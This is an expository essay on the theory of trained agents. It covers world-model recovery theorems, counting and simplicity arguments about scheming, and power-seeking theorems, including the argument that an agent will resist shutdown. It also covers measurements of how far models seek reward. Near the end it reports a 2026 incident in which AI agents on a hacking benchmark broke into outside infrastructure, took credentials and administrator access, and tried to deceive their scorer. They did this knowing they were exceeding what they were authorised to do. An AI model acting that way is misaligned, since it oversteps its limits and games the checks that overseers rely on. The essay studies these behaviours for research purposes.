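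A reviewer of the proposal compared it to a classic result about sorting. Ten items can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but 21 yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only 2,097,152 cases. Any method that sorts ten items by comparing pairs therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, on any computer. The hope is to prove equally general facts about agents.

Wentworth's main existing example of selection theorems is the coherence theorems. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Coherence theorems show that any strategy that isn't dominated in this way is equivalent to maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. They assume bets on outcomes defined in advance, something like money to bet with, and usually an agent with no internal state.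 Financial markets do have internal state, and a committee of agents with different utility functions describes them better than a single agent does.

Coherence theorems also concern consistency rather than knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about its environment.

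The Kelly criterion, a rule for repeated betting, is more directly about selection. Take an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. A bettor who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on each bet, and has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left after 20 bets. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth stakes 20% each time, and their wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. With probability 1, no other fixed fraction gives faster long-run growth. The criterion shows that bettors who act as if they cared about the logarithm of wealth will end up with most of the money, but not that anyone ought to care about it.

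Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, it proves much less than its famous slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the system as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and the theorem counts this policy as the model. But the policy can be constant. If a room stays at 20 degrees as long as the heater is off, "keep the heater off" is a perfect regulator that contains no information about the room.

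In Wentworth's repair, the "gooder regulator" theorem, the agent compresses its observations into a memory before it learns which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal performance is equivalent to a Bayesian posterior over the state of the system. The constant policy no longer works, because no single action is right for every task.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

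Richens and colleagues also use a variety of tasks, but they don't assume that the agent has a separate memory or that selection favours a small one. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). They define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error.

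An agent's simplest goals are to bring about a given state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such sub-goals has depth n, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every composite goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80% of the time.

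The proof is a procedure that recovers any of the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P, and the agent must press it 50 times.

1. Offer the agent an either-or goal. If its first move is to the left, the door must open at most k times. If its first move is to the right, the door must open more than k times.
2. Record the first move. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so a competent agent moves towards the likelier outcome.
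3. Repeat with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find the smallest k at which the agent goes left.
4. Divide that k by 50 to estimate P.

If P is 0.5, an optimal agent goes right up to k = 24 and left from k = 25, so the estimate is 25/50, which is exactly correct. An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late. The theorem limits the resulting error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

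Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth n = 101. At P = 0.5 the error is at most 0.07 for δ = 0 and 0.10 for δ = 0.5. The bound is quite loose in this example. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose an outcome half as likely as the alternative, so it can switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, and its choices still determine P to within 0.04.

For any δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper. For example, an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent, but maintains that rate on goals up to a depth of about 500,000, must still encode a probability of 0.5 to within 0.01. The agent doesn't need to be competent at every goal, because the proof uses only about n either-or goals for each probability.

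The procedure can miss rare events. If the door opens on average once in 1,000 presses, the chance that it never opens in 50 presses is 95%, so an optimal agent bets on "never" and the procedure estimates P as zero. A capable agent therefore need not have learned about a rare accident unless its goals are long enough for the accident to matter.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal myopic agent, whose goals must be achieved immediately after its first action, put no limits on any of the environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target, and left can be at least as good as right whether both actions succeed 1% of the time or 99% of the time. An agent has to encode the size of a probability only when its goals take several steps.

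### A test on an agent that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then applied a simplified version of the procedure to the agents, using goals of depth 10 to 600.

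Every agent failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret was at most 4%. The theorem's bound shrinks at the same rate, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

The test is less informative about the main claim, because the agents were model-based by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from the agents' choices alone, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

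For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 200, and did not fall further at greater depths. These agents had an average of 100 steps per combination of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives a typical error of about 0.03. The remaining error therefore probably comes from the agent's own model. This agrees with a variant of the theorem in which the agent is competent according to its own model instead of the true one, and the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

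### New goals and new environments

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment may still fail if the environment changes. In a related theorem from 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions affect what happens next.

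A causal model contains more than a table of transition probabilities. Suppose each state of the environment includes a barometer reading and the weather. The table gives the probability of every combination, so an agent can plan with it without knowing whether storms move the barometer or the barometer causes storms. If someone jams the needle, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict the weather. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

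Counterfactual questions are even harder. If two medicines each cure half of all patients, the table of cure rates is the same whether both cure the same people or each cures the half that the other doesn't. Even perfect skill at choosing medicines for new patients would not reveal whether someone whom the first medicine failed to cure would have recovered with the second. Nayebi (2026) proves this limit in *What Capable Agents Must Know* for agents of the kind that Richens and colleagues study.

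### Average regret and hidden states

Nayebi's main results relax three of the assumptions behind the 2025 theorem. The agent may use a stochastic policy, it may see only part of the environment's state, and its regret needs to be low only on average over a set of test goals. These changes bring the theory closer to practice, because deep reinforcement learning usually produces stochastic policies and no real agent meets a worst-case guarantee on every goal.

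The proofs rely on a lemma about a single choice between two options. If the options succeed with probabilities u and v, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

δ = w × |u − v| / max(u, v)

If the success chances are 0.9 and 0.1, choosing wrongly loses 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of the best achievable success chance, so an agent with 5% regret chooses wrongly about 5.6% of the time. If the chances are 0.55 and 0.45, an agent with the same regret could choose wrongly 27.5% of the time. At 0.505 and 0.495, an agent that always chose wrongly would have a regret of only 2%, so low regret is evidence of knowledge only where one choice is clearly better.

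For fully observed environments, Nayebi uses the same either-or goals and adds up how often the agent chooses "more than k". Only part of the resulting bound on the average error in the estimated probabilities shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With an average regret of 1%, the bound is about 0.03 at 10,000 attempts, ignoring a negligible term, and about 0.017 at a million. It can never fall below the average regret. This limit comes from the weaker assumption, because an agent with low average regret may fail completely on a few goals, and testing it on deeper goals doesn't recover the missing information.

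A small average error also allows large errors in a few places. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so 20 of them could be completely wrong with an average error of only 0.01. Those 20 could include some that matter for safety.

When the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden situations can look identical, and its choices no longer isolate a single probability. Nayebi therefore tests the agent's predictions with bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. An agent with low average regret must usually bet on the more likely outcome when the odds aren't close to even. Its bet shows whether it thinks the event is more likely than not, but an agent that thinks the event has a 60% chance makes the same bet as one that thinks it has a 90% chance.

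Offering the agent a lottery ticket as an alternative to the bet solves this. In each choice, the agent can either win if the event happens or win with a fixed probability, which is 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. If it thinks the event has a 72% chance, it will prefer the event to the first seven lotteries and the last three lotteries to the event, which gives an estimate of 7/10. With ten lotteries, the root mean square error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.15 for an agent with an average regret of 1%.

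The lemma also leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance of following one and a 10% chance of following the other. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories has to make the same bet, so its regret averages at least 44% over the two. If its memory merges such histories in a tenth of the tested cases, its regret is at least 4.4%. An agent with low regret must therefore keep most such histories distinct in memory.

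Nayebi derives further structure from particular sets of tests. If the right bet depends on a hidden regime, such as whether food is scarce, the agent's memory must track it. He compares such memory variables to emotions, though the proof shows only that the information must be present. He also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, provided that neither stores more than the tests require. That condition is unrealistic for neural networks. Even the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues often retained the relevant counts, and a transformer's context window holds the whole history. Such a system has the memory the theorem requires before training, but it must still learn how to use the history.

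Nayebi also cites other 2026 extensions of the 2025 theorem. Khetarpal et al. and Harwood et al. recover explicit models in fully observed settings, and Cifuentes deals with goals that the agent can fully observe.

### What an agent has to remember

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to act in several domains without being told which one it is in. Suppose two domains share a state that every nearly optimal policy passes through, and the good actions there in one domain are all bad in the other. The theorem shows that if an agent is nearly optimal in both domains, its memory at that state must be distributed differently in each. It gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, the distance must be at least 0.78 if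 the agent falls short of the optimum by 0.05, a wrong action loses 0.5, and the agent always reaches the shared state after about ten steps with a discount of 0.99.

A further theorem, about world models, shows that if an agent's memory is good enough to estimate the values of a set of one-step probe goals, the local transition probabilities can be decoded from it. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because the value of a goal that gives reward 1 for reaching a certain state on the next step is the probability of reaching that state. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that performs well must be able to estimate these values.

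Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas on small neural networks in a gridworld called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm. The agent knows which goal it has, but in half of the games the up and down controls are swapped, and it can find out only by trying one at the fork. The researchers trained each kind of agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated this eight times. They trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and its action, and compared the decoder with always guessing the most common next position.

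| Agent | Success rate | Decoder error at the fork | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Short window of recent steps | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

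Agents with memory did better than the agent without it. On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier couldn't tell from any agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. An untrained recurrent network would be a stricter comparison, since its memory might also separate the two cases.

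Some of the results have little to do with the theorem. A memoryless agent that always pressed "up" would reach the goal in half of the games, so a success rate of 0.19 reflects a failure of training as well as a lack of memory. Yamin and colleagues attribute it to contradictory learning signals at the fork. The recurrent network that was told the domain did no better than one that had to work it out, so missing information doesn't explain its shortfall either. The agent with the short window did best among those that weren't told the domain, but its internal state was the least useful of the three to the decoder.

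ForkWorld also doesn't quite fit the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for each domain. That policy already has the controls right and passes through the fork once, before an agent that hasn't been told the domain can have learned anything about it. No such agent can therefore come as close to the best policy as the theorem requires. The experiment supports the more basic idea that an agent has to remember what it learns about its controls.

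### From competent agents to trained networks

These theorems describe policies that meet a regret bound, and they apply to a network if it meets the same bound. They assume nothing about training, so they hold for any update rule and any inductive bias, but they can't predict whether gradient descent will produce a competent agent. The tests so far cover a planner in an environment with 20 states and small networks at a single fork, which are very far from a language model.

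The bound is hard for larger systems to satisfy, because the real world has far too many states for any agent to be competent at goals about each of them. Richens and colleagues treat this as a limit on AI. Where nobody can learn how an environment works, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long goals, and any agent there will have to keep learning as it goes. Alternatively, realistic agents may do well on the goals people actually give them without satisfying a bound over a whole family of either-or goals. In that case, the theorems imply much less about what those agents contain.

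Researchers also disagree about what counts as having a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since a general agent can't avoid learning a model. That is true if a model means information that someone could extract from the agent's choices. But a huge table listing the right first move for every either-or goal would also contain this information, and an agent using the table wouldn't plan or predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. Finding out how a network uses what it encodes requires looking inside it, as researchers have done when searching for belief states in transformers.

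An extracted model could still be useful for safety. Richens and colleagues suggest using it to check an agent's plans in domains that people don't understand well, and the model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. But the procedure assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives, so it is most trustworthy for agents whose cooperation is not in doubt. An agent that deliberately chose badly when questioned would violate the regret bound, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

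These theorems don't constrain anything the tasks never test, as Nayebi states explicitly. This limit applies to the corner-seeking mouse, which could do well in training without recording where the cheese was. The theorems also treat the goal as an input given to the agent, so they don't predict which goals an agent will pursue when nobody specifies one.

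## Arguments about which goals training selects

Selection theorems do not determine what goal an agent will have. People have tried to predict it from the fact that training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Some expect a capable AI to hide its real goals, while others expect it not to aim at reward at all.

### Counting goals

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training as a strategy, so that it can pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it at length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Carlsmith's counting argument runs as follows:

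1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training helps it survive to pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so SGD will probably select a schemer, other things being equal.

Suppose one model's goal is to help patients and another's is to fill the world's disks with prime numbers. If the second knows that wrong answers would lead its developers to retrain it, both will answer medical questions correctly. The second model has this reason to answer correctly only if it understands its own training, cares about what happens after the current episode, and expects its goal to survive.

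In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object to the third step. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get every training example right. Almost all of them get nearly everything else wrong. If SGD were equally likely to pick any of these functions, the network would virtually never learn to add, but it does. This isn't because networks can't represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but score below 53% on a test where guessing gets 50%. These networks are often close in parameter space to the one that ordinary SGD finds, which scores 98.5%.

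Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%.

Hubinger and others replied in the discussion of the essay that the count should cover parameter settings, not functions, because many more settings compute a simple function than a complex one. In the addition example, suppose the parameters are a long string of random bits, read as a program. A lookup table can fit the training data with the right answers to the 992 examples and random answers elsewhere. Each sum takes about 14.3 bits, so the 992 correct entries take about 14,200 bits, and the rest of the table can contain anything. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits,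 strings that contain it outnumber strings that contain such a table by about 2^13,000 to one, so by this count networks should generalize.

The same count can be applied to goals. Let g be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and s the number needed for the extra machinery of scheming. A schemer's goal can be whatever the leftover bits happen to encode, so

(settings that scheme) / (settings with the intended goal) ≈ 2^(g − s)

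Schemers are more common if s is smaller than g. The addition example therefore refutes the count over functions but not this one. Nobody knows either number. A capable agent already has to plan ahead and may know a lot about its own training, which makes s small. But a language model has learned a lot about what people want from its training text, which makes g small.

The success of deep learning is weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting. An overfitted network fails on test data, so researchers can see that SGD avoids overfitting. A schemer would pass the same tests, because it would have the same reasons to behave well on them as in training.

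Evidence from simpler agents favours Belrose and Pope's general outlook. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that was always at that end, and moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to correct this. Many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the simple goal of collecting the coin. However, it did not know it was in training, so it could not have schemed.

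Belrose and Pope also object that counting goals makes sense only if a model has something like a slot for a goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. They think "goal" is just a label for patterns in behaviour, and that training will produce many habits that each apply in certain contexts. They consider a general-purpose engine that can pursue any goal inefficient, because it has to keep information that is useless for the task at hand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog is trying to catch flies or small black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no exact answer, and that evolution only needed frogs that behave well in situations they were likely to meet. That is reasonable for frogs in a stable pond, but an AI agent may meet situations that its training didn't cover. There, a difference like the one between flies and black dots determines what the agent does,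 whether or not anyone calls it a goal.

Belrose and Pope estimated a chance of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously. Carlsmith estimated about 25% for goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with ordinary methods. The counting argument doesn't justify either figure, because its conclusion depends on two quantities that no one has measured.

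### Simple goals and fast ones

Simplicity arguments compare how simple the possible goals are. A schemer can have a very simple goal, since any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well, whereas the intended goal has to include the details of what people want. If SGD is biased towards simple solutions, this favours the schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. Description length depends on the language of the description, and in a language that gives short codes to likely outcomes, "simple" just means "likely". They also parody the argument. Outside its training data, an overfitted network could output a constant, which is simpler than the right answers, but SGD doesn't produce such networks. The parody is weaker than it looks, because the network would also need a rule for recognizing its training data, and that rule would be long. A schemer needs a similar rule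 for recognizing when it is safe to misbehave, but that rule may be much shorter if the model can work out the answer by reasoning instead of storing a list.

Speed is the main consideration against scheming. A schemer has to do the task and also keep track of what it is pretending. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, so it doesn't penalize this extra work. A speed prior does, by an amount that depends on the prior's form. One common measure, due to Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. By that measure, a schemer that needs twice as much computation as an honest model is penalized by only one extra bit, which would hardly matter if its goal were 50 bits shorter. In a real network, the number of layers limits how much computation fits into each step. If scheming takes computation away from the task, the model earns less reward, and training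 selects against scheming directly. A model that can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers has much more computation available for both.

Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also prefer functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is checking. These points have some force, but language models give the opposite answer after a change as small as adding "not" to a question, and long written reasoning lets them carry out more steps than a single pass allows.

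The local learning coefficient would be a better guide to simplicity than intuition. Elliott and colleagues were able to estimate it for the two goals of their simulated mouse because they had agents with each goal. Doing the same for scheming would require a language model known to scheme and an otherwise similar one known not to.

### Two outcomes against one

Power-seeking theorems describe what most goals have in common, rather than which goal an agent has. Suppose an agent can go left to outcome A, or right to a choice between outcomes B and C. It stays in whatever outcome it reaches, and each outcome gives some reward per step.

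There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, such as 1, 5 and 9, to the three outcomes. In four of them the largest reward is at B or C, on the right, so going right is optimal for two thirds of the assignments. With one outcome on the left and nine on the right, it would be optimal for nine tenths.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues generalized this to any finite environment with known transition probabilities. If the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, plus some more, then for most rewards a sufficiently patient optimal agent prefers the first action. As in the example, "most" refers to permutations of the rewards. They define the power of a state roughly as the average value an optimal agent can get from it across possible rewards. If rewards are independent and uniform between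 0 and 1, power is 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. Being switched off usually leaves few options, so the theorem suggests that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid it.

The result depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent must take an extra step without reward to go right, and rewards are uniform as above, the share of rewards that favour going right is 2γ/3. This is 66% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5 it is only 33%, so most rewards would favour the smaller set of options.

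It also seems to depend on optimality, which no trained network achieves in a complicated world. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough. An agent is retargetable if exchanging the rewards of two outcomes also changes which one it tends to choose. Suppose the agent chooses outcomes at random but favours those with higher rewards. Averaged over the six assignments, it ends up at A a third of the time, because the assignments treat all three outcomes alike. It goes right the other two thirds of the time, however noisy its choices are. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever the rewards are, because that agent is not retargetable.

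Neither theorem establishes which goals training produces. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random and pursues it optimally. In situations that never came up in training, the rewards are unconstrained and can be permuted as before. If someone tries to shut the agent down in such a situation, and shutdown leads to one outcome while refusal leads to nine, about nine tenths of the compatible goals favour refusal.

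This step has the same problem as the counting argument. It gives equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to new situations, but networks don't generalize like that. If an agent learned in thousands of situations to stop when asked, extending that rule to a new situation is much simpler than adopting an arbitrary list of preferences. The theorem is more persuasive when training never involved anything like shutdown, because then there is no pattern to extend.

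Developers don't choose rewards at random either. They can give a high reward to accepting shutdown, and if the agent really pursues that reward, it doesn't matter that most permutations of it would favour refusal. The theorems are best read as a warning that developers must choose rewards deliberately, not as an estimate of the probability that a particular trained agent will seek power.

### Reward as an update signal

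The arguments so far treat training as a search for goals that score well. Turner argues that this is misleading for reinforcement learning. In a policy gradient method, reward only determines how much more or less probable an update makes the chosen action. The policy doesn't have to represent reward or have it as a goal.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. If an agent has earned reward only by eating pizza, its updates strengthened whatever led it to the pizza, such as following the smell. If it never took control of the reward signal in training, no update strengthened that behavior. Turner concludes that such agents won't come to value reward for its own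 sake.

He limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, but it can fail even there. Mikulik and colleagues trained a bandit network with policy gradients, and it learned to use the rewards it sees within each game to decide which lever to pull, so a simple update rule produced a policy that itself seeks reward. Language models have another route to seeking reward, because their training text discusses reinforcement learning and graders. They can form a concept of what a grader rewards without ever tampering with one.

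Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 as a more general way to reason about this. They divide a model's thinking into cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to keep it. In a coding task, for example, working code passes the tests, passing the tests brings reward, and reward preserves the patterns that produced the code. Several kinds of pattern do well under this process:

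- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something closely tied to it, such as a high score or being deployed.
- Schemers aim at something else in the long run and seek reward as a means.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as passing visible tests and pleasing the user, that together earned high reward in training.

At their best, all of these behave the same way in training, including cheating wherever cheating is rewarded. Their behaviour differs after training. A fitness-seeker might cheat on a new kind of test in a way it has never used before, whereas a kludge would be more likely to repeat methods it has already used.

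Selection on behaviour therefore can't determine which of them training produces. That depends on which one SGD finds more easily, so the model needs the same estimates of simplicity and speed that the earlier arguments lack. Most of what a coding model has to learn is how to write code, and a drive to score well on tests, though it looks simple, is a small part of that. Training is likely to produce this drive only if it replaces many separate habits. The model also leaves out later changes, such as when an AI system reflects on its own goals or picks up new ones from other AI systems.

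### Motives in trained models

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy read the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style 80% of the time and the second copy uses it 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points in the grader's favour.

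They applied this to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise not to use a tool and then can't finish its task without it. The late checkpoint's willingness to break the promise depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than the early checkpoint's did.

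The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. For a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. But the test doesn't show why a model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal, so the results are consistent with both fitness-seekers and schemers. They are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's claim, in which reinforcement learning would leave a model indifferent to what its grader rewards.

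The most detailed evidence about motives outside a controlled experiment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each had to use a specified vulnerability to obtain a piece of secret data called a "flag". Early reports assumed that they wanted the answers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the system had kept to its assigned goal but pursued it in an unexpected way.

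*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) complicates this. It reports a later investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Many agents had impossible tasks, since the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be hacked through the specified vulnerability. Within hours, agents on an unsanctioned message board had worked out how the test generated its flags, which was enough to pass every task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended method, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agents' behaviour followed a false belief about the grader, which is the dependence that Højmark and colleagues measured.

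Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour and label their motives, allowing several per agent.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
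| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labelling, was also one of the models in the attack.

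The behavioural selection model came closest to predicting this. Before the incident, it already included score-seeking among the likely results of training, and it implies that a score-seeker would use new methods when familiar ones fail. The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is hard to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading that the agents stayed faithful to the goal they had been set, unless that goal was simply to pass.

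Score-seeking alone doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. Agents shared discoveries that had no benefit for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that others could learn from them. Many of these volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing because they had seen the flag too early. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. But that agent still had a very large budget left, and others persuaded it to give it up. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had rewarded cooperation between agents in some cases, which would make the result look more like a kludge. The agents' scruples were also inconsistent. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering, although the email would have gone out through a sandbox that the agents had hacked.

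The counting argument for scheming did not predict these motives. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, and found no sign of a shared long-term aim. This is only modest evidence against scheming in these models, because a careful schemer would leave few traces and the investigators relied on an AI system to look for them.

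Power-seeking theorems match the evidence somewhat better. Two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials, and by the end some had administrator access to OpenAI's internal package repository. This fits the idea that access is useful for almost any goal. But these agents were pursuing a particular goal that access obviously helped, so their behaviour doesn't test a claim about goals drawn at random.

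The incident can't show how training produced these motives. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out, and OpenAI has since deactivated the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. The o3 checkpoints are better evidence on this point because they show that sensitivity to the grader grew as reinforcement learning went on.

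## Why meta-training produces approximately Bayes-optimal agents

Researchers can't yet predict which goals a large training run will give a model, but they can predict much more about how a network will learn if they know the distribution of its training tasks. In meta-training, one network with a memory trains on many tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Like the bandit network, it adapts to each task only through its memory. Ortega, Wang and colleagues showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that a network that does this as well as possible behaves like a Bayesian agent whose prior is the distribution of tasks.

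### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

For a prediction problem, each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a task θ with probability P(θ).
2. Let the task generate a sequence x.
3. Have the network forecast each symbol from the ones before it, and adjust its parameters to lower the log loss.

The network sees x but never θ. Over all tasks, the sequence x turns up with probability

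ξ(x) = Σ over θ of P(θ) × P(x | θ)

Let ρ(x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its forecasts. Its loss on x is −log ρ(x), which equals −log ξ(x) + log(ξ(x)/ρ(x)). Averaging over sequences gives

expected loss = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ)

The entropy H(ξ) measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and no network can change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ agree on every sequence. It is also a sum over the steps of the sequence, so the loss reaches its minimum only if the network's forecast equals ξ's after every history that can occur. By Bayes' rule, that forecast is

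ξ(next | history) = Σ over θ of P(θ | history) × P(next | θ, history)

This is the posterior predictive, the average of the tasks' own forecasts weighted by the posterior.

Among all the training sequences that begin with a given history, the hidden tasks occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A network that learns how often each continuation follows that history has therefore learned the posterior predictive, without having to apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

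### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin whose probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every number of heads in ten tosses, from 0 to 10, is then equally likely, so out of 1.1 million sequences, about 100,000 have seven heads in the first ten tosses. Bayes' rule gives the next toss an 8/12 chance of heads, so it comes up heads in about 66,700 of these sequences. The single forecast that minimises loss over these 100,000 sequences is about 0.667, so training pushes the network towards 8/12 without its being given the rule.

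Training corrects larger errors more strongly. On that toss, a network that ignores the record and predicts 0.5 incurs an extra loss of 0.08 bits, while one that predicts the observed frequency, 0.7, incurs an extra loss of only 0.004 bits. Training therefore rules out crude strategies much sooner than it separates a nearly Bayesian answer from an exact one.

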